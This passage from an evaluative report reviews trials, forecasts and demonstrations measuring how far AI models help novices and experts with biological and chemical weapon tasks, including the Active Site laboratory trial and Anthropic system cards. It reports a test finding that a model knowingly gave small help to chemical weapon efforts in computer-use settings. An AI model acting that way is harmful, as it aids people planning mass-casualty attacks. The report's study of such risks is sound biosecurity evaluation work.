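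Having the same ten people alternate between working with and without the model lets each person serve as their own comparison, so differences in talent cancel out. But someone who learns from the model may later use the lesson when working without it, which would make the uplift look smaller. The sample is also only ten people, however many questions they answered. All ten described themselves as novices in biology, but some participants in the study had experience in testing language models and writing prompts for them. They therefore represent beginners who have practised with chatbots better than beginners who have barely used one.

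Participants used commercial models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so safeguards were on. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. The claim in the body of the paper is weaker: 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty in their written comments. Many of the questions were ordinary laboratory problems that a model would have little reason to refuse, so the figure is weaker evidence of how safeguards would respond to someone openly planning an attack.

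The most quoted finding is that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given | 25% | 33% |

Novices could spend up to 90 minutes on each question in these three tests, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes. Extra time alone probably doesn't explain the novices' result, because the scores of novices without models hardly changed with more time. But novices with models did improve with time on most tests, including the one on human pathogens, and experts might also have scored higher with another hour. Zhang and colleagues collected each novice's best guess every 30 minutes, so it would be fairer to compare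 the experts with the novices' 30-minute answers. The novices also answered only 60 of the 322 virology questions, and the experts had not necessarily seen the same ones.

Even with equal time, comparing novices who had a model with experts who did not would show only that a model can make up for missing expertise on written questions. No experts in the study had a model, so the comparison would not show that a novice can match an expert when both use the same one.

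Access to models made no significant difference on one task, a long virology design exercise. People with models scored 53%, compared with 58% for the control group. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the exercise was based on, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage, since the remaining work was to read and apply the paper. An accidental omission from the instructions also makes the result harder to interpret. If the researchers are right, much of the uplift on such tasks comes from help finding the right source, and an attacker who already has it would gain less.

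### When the model does better alone

Zhang and colleagues found that the best model working alone outscored the people using models on most of the tests. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and assisted novices scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%. Participants were rejecting correct answers or failing to ask for them. About half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed, and those who deferred more to the models did better.

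The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Assisted novices scored 28% on it, and the best model alone scored 21%. The researchers take this as a sign that people and models work well together on open-ended problems. However, some participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, while the models answered from a single prompt, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early. With only 18 questions, a few leaked answers could explain the gap.

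On the virology protocol task, trained biologists also seem to have contributed little that the model lacked. When Anthropic ran Mythos Preview alone, its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 for the PhD-level participants who used it.

A trial measures the users as well as the model, so results from 2025 may understate what the same models could do for people who have learned to use them. The model's score when tested alone isn't necessarily a better guide to risk, because a person planning from scratch has no ready-made questions to ask it. In the scenario trial, when participants started from a bad idea, the model gave them fluent help in pursuing it.

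### Whose uplift matters

Specialists disagree about whether to worry more about novices or about people who already have training. The case for watching novices is that far more people lack a biology degree than have one, so if expertise has been the main barrier to biological attack, a tool that supplies it enlarges the pool of people who could try. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion from their results. Others worry more about experts because they start much closer to success, so a small amount of help could be enough for them to succeed, and because they can tell when a model is wrong.

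Whether a model adds more risk by helping beginners or experts depends on how likely beginners are to succeed without it and how many people in each group would attempt the harmful task. Planning trials provide neither figure. Suppose 10,000 beginners and 20 experts attempt the task. If a model raises the beginners' success rate tenfold, from 1 in a million to 10 in a million, the expected number of extra successes is 0.09. If it raises the experts' rate from 10% to 15%, the expected number is 1, so the experts matter more, even though their rate rises only 1.5-fold. But if the beginners start at 1 in 10,000 and improve tenfold, they add nine expected successes, compared with one from the experts.

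The trials offer conflicting evidence about whether novices or experts gain more. In OpenAI's 2024 study, PhD-level experts gained more than students, but the experts had a less restricted model. In Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4, contractors gained 38 percentage points over their control group and PhD-level participants gained about 22, but the two groups had different tasks. No trial described here gave novices and experts the same task and the same version of a model, which is the comparison needed to resolve the dispute.

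Less formal evidence is also divided. The specialists who probed Mythos Preview for Anthropic tended to agree that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that this impression might arise because people cannot see a model's mistakes outside their own field. This is a serious objection, because it would make any novice's report of being helped unreliable. But in a chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5, in which seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model.

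The weak point in the argument about novices is how much they would have to be able to do. PhD-level biologists using a 2026 model with its safeguards removed could not write a protocol free of fatal errors. People with less training would have to do at least as well on paper and then carry out the work. Beating experts on short questions does not show that novices could do this. The evidence on novices is also getting old. The Scale AI and SecureBio study came out in February 2026, but its participants used models from the first half of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 card reports no repeat of the earlier planning trial with less specialised participants.

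Researchers who study experts face a different difficulty. Anthropic found that specialists could already construct largely feasible catastrophic scenarios, so a lack of knowledge may not be what limits them. If so, a model mainly saves them time, and a trial that scores the quality of a plan will miss most of the effect. Anthropic tried to measure speed in one exercise, which paired six biologists with experienced users of Claude Mythos 5 and asked each pair to design a defence for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. The pairs took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. The estimated saving is large, but no pair did the task without AI to confirm it.

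The same exercise included general microbiologists, a group that the two camps tend to overlook in their argument. Three of the six biologists were generalists and three were plant disease specialists, and two of the three generalist pairs outscored every specialist pair. Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is weak evidence because there were so few pairs. If the two kinds of biologist were equally good with the model, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, and they could also do so by luck if specialists were still somewhat better.

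Even so, trained scientists working outside their own speciality seem to be the people to watch first. They can do laboratory work and catch many of a model's mistakes, but they lack the specific knowledge that models supply well. They also far outnumber the specialists in any one dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's recent trials mostly recruit such people. A government deciding how to protect against widely available chatbots still needs evidence about novices, because almost all users are novices. Trials with PhD-level participants are more relevant to deciding which scientists should have access to models with fewer restrictions.

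## Trials in a working laboratory

Someone can write a good plan without being able to carry it out. Laboratory trials test practical ability directly by giving people a bench, equipment and a goal, then checking what they produce. These trials are slow and expensive, so researchers have run few of them, and most have been tiny.

### Two pilots

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no uplift. A study of that size can detect only a very large effect. If four of the eight had a model, the result would have been statistically significant only if all four succeeded and the other four failed.

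*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which ten of its employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model finished, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and chemical tests confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without. Even the first-attempt gap could easily be luck, because a gap at least that large in the model's favour would occur about one time in four if the model had no effect.

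The pilot's design also made uplift hard to find. Specialists helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which probably narrowed any difference between the groups. The task was too easy to show much uplift, because most participants without the model eventually completed it.

The researchers learned more from watching people work. In early tests they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a confident mistake does more harm at the bench than in a written test, because it can waste hours and lead a beginner to improvise unsafely. Switching to o1, which gave written instructions, seemed to solve the problem, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

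### How the Active Site trial worked

The largest public trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The novices could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not typical members of the public.

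Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus are the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, so the trial's main measure was whether a participant completed all three. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected. They set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Participants could try each task as many times as they liked.

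The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (separate filters that screen for dangerous content) turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group, which gave the trial a cleaner baseline than most. Four of the 76 later reported occasionally using AI to study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

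The team pre-registered the trial, recording in advance what it would measure. This stops researchers from looking at the data and then choosing whichever measure gives the most interesting answer. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which ones came from participants with access to models. After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for producing a virus to match what its own staff could achieve with the supplies provided, but it did so before learning who was in which group.

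The trial was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers; Sentinel Bio, which makes grants for biosecurity; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and staff from several AI companies helped with the design and operations. Those companies benefit from a finding of little uplift. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and blind assessment against pre-registered measures made it hard for anyone to influence the result.

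### What the trial found

Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, and five of them had no AI model.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
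| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval in the table includes 1, the value that indicates no effect. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

The clearest sign that the model helped was in cell culture (growing cells), but whether the result is statistically significant depends on which participants are included. Among all 153, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059, just above the usual 5% threshold). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025, below the threshold).

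The analysis of all 153 people is safer, because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. That was probably a minor problem in this trial, since the smaller analysis leaves out 13 people with models and 12 without. A bigger problem is that both P values come from one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit from the models, not for harm. The more common two-sided test would roughly double them, putting the lower one right at the 5% threshold. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the extra chances of a false positive. Still, people with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts, so some real benefit on this task seems likely.

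Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues devised an additional analysis after the trial that combined the results of all five tasks. It carries less weight than a pre-registered analysis would. They estimate that access to models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) For the core tasks, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

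They also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The completion rate was higher in the model group for every step except the last one in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than leads on 21 of 22 independent steps would be, because someone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so one early lead can be counted several times. The result was less striking on the pre-registered measure of partial progress, which used a single milestone in each task. The model group was ahead on three of the four milestones, and no difference was statistically significant.

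### Why the trial was too small

The planners expected far more people to succeed than did. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They aimed for about 75 people per group, which would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large.

In fact, only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to about 12%, and only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. The trial would have needed at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

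The trial was still large enough to rule out the gain of almost 22 percentage points that its planners had assumed. The confidence interval for the actual difference runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. The data therefore exclude a large percentage-point rise in the share of novices who succeed, but not a doubling of that share.

Outside forecasters were too optimistic as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the main result before they knew it. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were biosecurity experts and virologists.

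| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts. Their biggest mistake was expecting more than four times as many novices to succeed without AI as actually did. Only 17 virologists gave forecasts, so the differences between groups of forecasters are uncertain, but the result is a reason for caution when experts describe laboratory work as easy to learn.

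The survey also asked about the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters considered an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. So they thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only roughly double the risk of such an outbreak.

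### Three headlines from one paper

A journalist could accurately report that access to AI models made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core tasks, and an editor could shorten this to "no uplift". Another journalist could write "modest uplift" based on the estimate of 1.42, as the paper's abstract more or less does. A statistician could call the trial inconclusive because the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

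"No uplift" is the least defensible of the three, because an interval that includes both a fall of three-quarters and a rise of more than 150% cannot show that there was no effect. "Inconclusive" is right for the relative effect on completing the core tasks, but it leaves out the useful finding that models did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers. "Modest uplift" is the best short description of the results on individual tasks, if the writer adds "probably". Active Site takes a similar view in its summary, where it expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect" and adds that measuring the effect precisely would take a larger sample.

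All three headlines also need to be read with the trial's limits in mind. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. These simplifications made success easier in the trial than it would be in reality. But participants also had to stop after eight weeks and could not study at home or ask other people for advice, and real attackers would face none of these restrictions. The trial therefore allows a fair comparison between two groups of novices, but it gives a poor estimate of how many people could build a dangerous virus.

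The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AISI, published two months earlier in December 2025, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that models make non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus, and that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a model.

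These findings do not contradict the Active Site trial. The fivefold figure is about writing a plan, even though AISI tested feasibility in a laboratory. The claim about novices cannot show uplift without a baseline. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the planners had expected to be hard for beginners. Without that group, the 69% success rate of people with models would have looked like far stronger evidence of uplift.

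### Where the model group went wrong

The trial did not explain why models that outscored virologists on tests helped so little. A popular explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words. On this view, a chatbot could explain each task but could not give anyone a trained eye or steady hands.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that weakens this explanation. They examined the DNA task, in which people with models had done slightly worse than people without them. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose a workable combination from the materials on offer. This step was computational and required no manual skill, so a model should have been able to help with it.

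The original paper had suggested that nearly everyone got this step right. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the trial's researchers coded 56 of those 60 as having requested the correct ones. Since only 12 people completed the task, most failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, and another four had chosen an unsuitable method for a correct one. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

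| | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| People whose choices could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| People who completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Implied success rate at the bench | 21% | up to 41% |

Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate for hands-on work "could be as high as 41%", which is best read as an upper bound. The 29 people who made workable choices were probably more careful or more able than the other 31, who would probably have done worse at the bench even with the right materials. If all 31 would have failed, the rate for all 60 would be 20%. Coding only the last attempt may also push the figure up, because someone who made the right choice early on, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong combination counts as a selection failure, not a bench failure. The true rate could be higher than 41% if the people who chose badly would have been better at the bench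 than those who chose well, but that seems unlikely.

Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not complete the task, 31 made choices in their last attempt that could not have worked, however skilled their lab work. They chose wrongly partly because the models had misled them, a problem that Hong and colleagues had already noticed on this task.

If better advice had led all 60 people to make a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group in the actual trial. This estimate is generous and covers only one task, but it shows that better models could change the trial's result without anyone becoming more skilled at lab work.

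The reanalysis undermines predictions that models will continue to provide little uplift, because such predictions usually assume that the main obstacle was one models cannot remove. It does not show that models provided more uplift in 2025 than the trial found. Participants who failed because of bad advice still failed, so the comparison between the two groups stands.

SecureBio has some stake in the answer because it built the virology benchmark whose practical value the trial had called into question. The recoding is still persuasive because it relies on what participants wrote down at the time rather than on anyone's opinions.

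### How much of a barrier tacit knowledge is

Some of the trial's evidence supports the view that tacit knowledge matters. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people wanted to watch the work being done. Between the second week and the last, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. At least 17 of 29 people failed at the DNA task even with workable choices.

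The models helped most clearly with cell culture, which the planners had expected to depend heavily on technique and a practised eye. They gave no measurable help in assembling DNA, the task with the large computational part. This pattern is harder to explain by saying that models could not supply tacit knowledge, because they should then have helped least with cell culture. A simpler explanation is that the models of 2025 could give reliable step-by-step instructions for a standard procedure but made mistakes when a task required close analysis.

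In October 2026, SecureBio scientists argued that people overrate the barrier because the term covers too many different things. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn:

- Manual techniques take days with supervision, or weeks without it.
- Running a whole procedure in order and recognising common problems take weeks to months.
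- Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years.

They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, which many people already have. They note that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology.

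These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills, but not that they can learn them alone. Students have teachers, and graduates have had years of practice. The trial is a better test of learning without help, and its results are mixed. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which supports Jia and colleagues, but only five of 76 completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. The surveyed virologists also thought beginners would find the work manageable, and over eight weeks they were badly wrong. Neither result shows what a persistent beginner could do in a year.

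Jia and colleagues' argument is also mainly about risk and does not automatically support claims of uplift. If beginners can learn the basic skills from videos and practice, governments have less protection than they thought, but a chatbot also has less to add. A model provides the most uplift when it supplies something that people need and cannot easily get elsewhere. In the DNA task, that was correct advice at the selection step, which 2025 models often failed to provide.

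*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), another University of Virginia commentary, describes how a novice could avoid doing the lab work by designing an experiment with AI and having trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. It contrasts the Active Site trial with the Scale AI and SecureBio study of written questions, and concludes that AI is removing the mental obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. That was a reasonable reading in March 2026, but the later reanalysis weakens the contrast because many of the supposedly physical failures in the Active Site trial turned out to be mental.

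How well people used the models also affected what they got from them. People sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, which could have helped them interpret their cells or equipment. Neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success at cell culture. Both comparisons are weak evidence about whether heavier use helps, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

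### Cost, timing and how quickly the results age

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew lessons from it in an essay for METR, where he works. The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so the trial's cost falls between those of two benchmarks developers already rely on. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial took a team of four more than a year, including time to design the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants.

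Because developers usually release a model within weeks of finishing it, Righetti proposes running a laboratory trial about twice a year and using the results to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do. Each trial could cover several models, since most of the costs are fixed. But every added model makes the groups smaller unless the organisers recruit more people, and the 2025 groups were already too small.

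Righetti notes that the plan works only if a developer can withdraw a model or strengthen its safeguards after a worrying trial result, so it does not suit open-weight models. Because safeguards take months to develop, he wants companies to build them before a trial shows they are needed, and to decide in advance what result would require switching them on.

He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts. Novices attempting known procedures are the easiest case to study. Teams of experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

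Trial results start to become outdated before the trial ends. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The paper appeared in February 2026, and the reanalysis almost nine months later. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled poorly written prompts much better.

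The model group's result goes out of date faster than the internet group's. The model group's 5.2% success rate was achieved with products that are now well over a year old. The internet group's 6.6% depends on what beginners can learn from websites and videos, which changes much more slowly. Righetti counts this baseline among the trial's main achievements, because experts had previously disagreed widely about what unaided novices could do. A future trial could compare new models with this baseline, but it would still need its own internet group, because five successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

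After seeing the result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of participants using models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%. That range is remarkably narrow, given that four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions and did not know how many participants had failed at the computational step. Their forecasts for newer models now look too low.

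The way people receive help is also changing. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system from a team at Stanford and Princeton. A camera in the goggles films the wearer's hands, and a display warns them if they reach for the wrong tube. This could provide some of the help that participants in 2025 looked for on YouTube. However, the Los Alamos volunteers found it distracting to use an AI that could see and speak, and it referred to buttons that did not exist. Only a trial with a comparison group can show whether newer systems have overcome those problems.

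Active Site has said it is committed to repeating its trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials of more advanced models as future work, and expected that those trials could show greater uplift.

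## Demonstrations and expert opinion in chemistry and biological design

In a demonstration, specialists get a result with an AI system and publish it, which is much quicker than running a laboratory trial. A single success can refute a claim that AI cannot do something. It does not show whether the specialists needed the system or whether a beginner could have succeeded with it, because nobody tested either case.

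Most of the public evidence on AI and chemical weapons consists of demonstrations and the opinions of a few specialists. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* points out that over the past two decades, concern about research that could do harm as well as good has centred on biology and advanced AI, and chemistry has received far less attention.

### The list of 40,000 molecules

The best-known demonstration in chemistry began when a Swiss government laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to speak at a conference about how drug-discovery AI could be misused. The company had a model that proposed new drug molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. For the talk, its staff redirected the model to look for toxic molecules.

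In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Ekins and three co-authors report that the model took less than six hours to list 40,000 molecules that met their cut-off. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Others were new, and the company's software predicted that many of these would be more toxic than the known agents.

People still cite the result. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review of cancer-drug research, describes it as tens of thousands of candidate molecules generated in under six hours, and adds that nobody made or tested any of them. According to the review, the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, but not that the listed molecules were toxic.

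The figure of 40,000 is therefore a count of predictions, and a long list of predictions can contain few correct ones. Suppose a program screens a million molecules for a property that only 1,000 of them have. It identifies 900 of those but also wrongly selects 2% of the rest, which is almost 20,000 molecules. Only about 4% of its list would be correct. These numbers are invented, and the share of correct predictions in the 2022 list is unknown. The known agents on that list are a sign that the predictions had some value, but those entries added no new information.

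The "six hours" covers only the computer's running time. The company's staff had spent decades applying computers to drug research, and they already had the model. Fabio Urbina, the paper's lead author, told Scientific American that the exercise "wasn’t any different from something we had done before". The exercise showed what experienced specialists could do with their own software. It did not test whether an outsider could have done the same, or how far the specialists would have got without AI.

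The magazine's headline, *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, overstated the result, because the software proposes molecules but cannot make them. The paper had encouraged this reading by calling its exercise "a computational proof of concept for making biochemical weapons".

Making a weapon would involve much more. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, Margaret Kosal, who studies weapons and technology at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says that producing such chemicals and handling them safely takes advanced expertise and suitable materials. This is difficult even for known chemicals, and harder for new ones whose properties nobody has studied. Kosal accepts that AI design tools might lower barriers for an extremely motivated group, such as a sophisticated state programme. On this view, those most likely to gain already have chemists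 and laboratories.

The paper succeeded as a warning that a tool could be misused, and its authors withheld the technical details. Ekins has since listed the interest that followed, including invitations from the White House and international arms-control bodies and a call from the FBI. He has also asked whether the work should have been published at all. The paper did not measure uplift or claim to.

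### What developers publish about chemistry

The 2022 model was a specialised design tool. For general-purpose chatbots, the main public evidence on chemical weapons comes from developers, and Anthropic's system cards show that there is little of it.

In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that it ran no chemical risk evaluations of its own because it was prioritising the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It relied on outside partners for chemical assessments and monitored use of the model for chemical risks. Prioritising biology is a sensible way to use scarce expert time, because a disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Secrecy may also have influenced the decision. Anthropic says in the card that it publishes no results from its nuclear testing with the US government, which shares only high-level findings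 with the company, but the card does not give that explanation for chemistry.

Two months later, Anthropic asked two experts in defence against chemical weapons to probe Claude Mythos Preview. The card reports in one sentence that their findings mirrored those of the biology experts. It gives no chemistry ratings, while the biology results run to several pages of trials and test scores. According to the card, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so its findings do not show what the new model adds beyond other current models.

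Later cards contain a little more about chemistry. Anthropic reports that the three chemistry experts who assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 disagreed sharply. Two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of 0. All the automated tests in the weapons section of that model's card are about biology.

Anthropic gives a joint verdict on chemical and biological risk, concluding that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The published summary does not separate the two fields, and most of the published evidence is biological, so quoting the verdict as a finding about chemical weapons could mislead. Anyone using such a verdict in a decision about chemicals should ask the developer which tests involved chemistry.

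Controlled comparisons of people with and without a model are rare in chemistry, and the two described earlier in this report both have serious limits. Gupta and colleagues included chemical scenarios in their planning study but did not confirm that model access materially improved on public tools in chemistry. Anthropic's chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5 had only ten participants, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 2.2 standard deviations or more, nearly three times the minimum for OpenAI's 2024 biology study. No laboratory trial of chemical uplift appears to be public.

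Expert opinion fills some of the gap, because specialists can spot errors in a model's advice that a beginner would miss and can judge whether a plan is workable. They are less reliable at estimating uplift, because they have to imagine what someone would have managed without the model. The virologists who forecast the Active Site result, for example, greatly overestimated how well unaided novices would do. Nothing suggests that chemists would be better at this, and a panel of two or three is too small for individual errors to cancel out.

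The lack of evidence is not a reason to assume the risk is low. Anthropic blocks the most dangerous chemical weapons content and monitors for other misuse, although it has published only weak evidence of how much its models would help. Such precautions can be justified before anyone has shown uplift, as long as nobody later cites them as proof of uplift.

### How a finding about willingness became one about ability

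In February 2026, a sentence about chemical weapons in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 led to a series of misleading news stories. The sentence was in a list of findings copied from the model's system card. Anthropic had tested the model in settings where it operates a computer through the screen, as a person would, and found that both Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in these settings, including "knowingly supporting—in small ways—efforts toward chemical weapon development and other heinous crimes".

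This finding is about the model's willingness to help, which in some tests it did even after recognising that a task served a terrible purpose. The sentence does not describe the help or indicate whether it was correct, hard to find elsewhere or of practical use. Tidying a spreadsheet for an imaginary plotter would fit the description, even though anyone could do it. There is also no comparison with people working without the model. Anthropic was running no chemical risk evaluations of its own at the time, so the sentence could not have been summarising in-house tests of chemical ability.

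The coverage made it sound like one:

- SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) left "in small ways" out of the headline and the opening sentence, although the article quoted the full phrase further down.
- NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* told readers that the AI had "assisted in developing chemical weapons", which suggests that someone was developing them. The finding came from tests.
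- Upstox, an Indian investment platform with a news service, introduced the finding by saying that the model had shown capabilities its researchers called unprecedented among the company's systems.

SOFX's headline is defensible word by word, since "assisted" is close to "supporting" and the headline does say "in testing". But most people will take it to mean that the model knows how to make chemical weapons and can teach others. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) came closer by describing "some vulnerability" to such use, because the finding is about the safeguards.

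Some coverage was also misleadingly reassuring. SOFX followed the chemical weapons claim with Anthropic's judgement that the overall risk of catastrophe was very low. But that judgement was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes largely on its own, such as tampering with safety research. Anthropic excluded threats that centrally involve deliberate misuse by people. METR, an outside reviewer of the report, agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was also assessing the model's own misaligned actions. Neither judgement covers how much the model would help someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon.

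The finding still deserved attention, even though it did not show that chemical weapons had become easier to make. If a highly capable model can be talked into helping, or fails to refuse, its safeguards need work. Officials could reasonably have asked Anthropic how often this happened, what kind of help the model gave and whether the company had fixed the problem.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

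Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete bacteriophage genomes. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, animals or plants. Genome language models learn from genetic sequences much as chatbots learn from text. The team released a preprint in September 2025, and the journal Science published the study in August 2026.

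According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the team generated thousands of candidate genomes and selected nearly 300. They built 285, and 16 of those, or about one in 18, produced working phages. Some of the 16 beat a well-studied natural phage in direct laboratory competition. A mixture of them also killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage. CAS, the chemical information division of the American Chemical Society, adds that a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do this.

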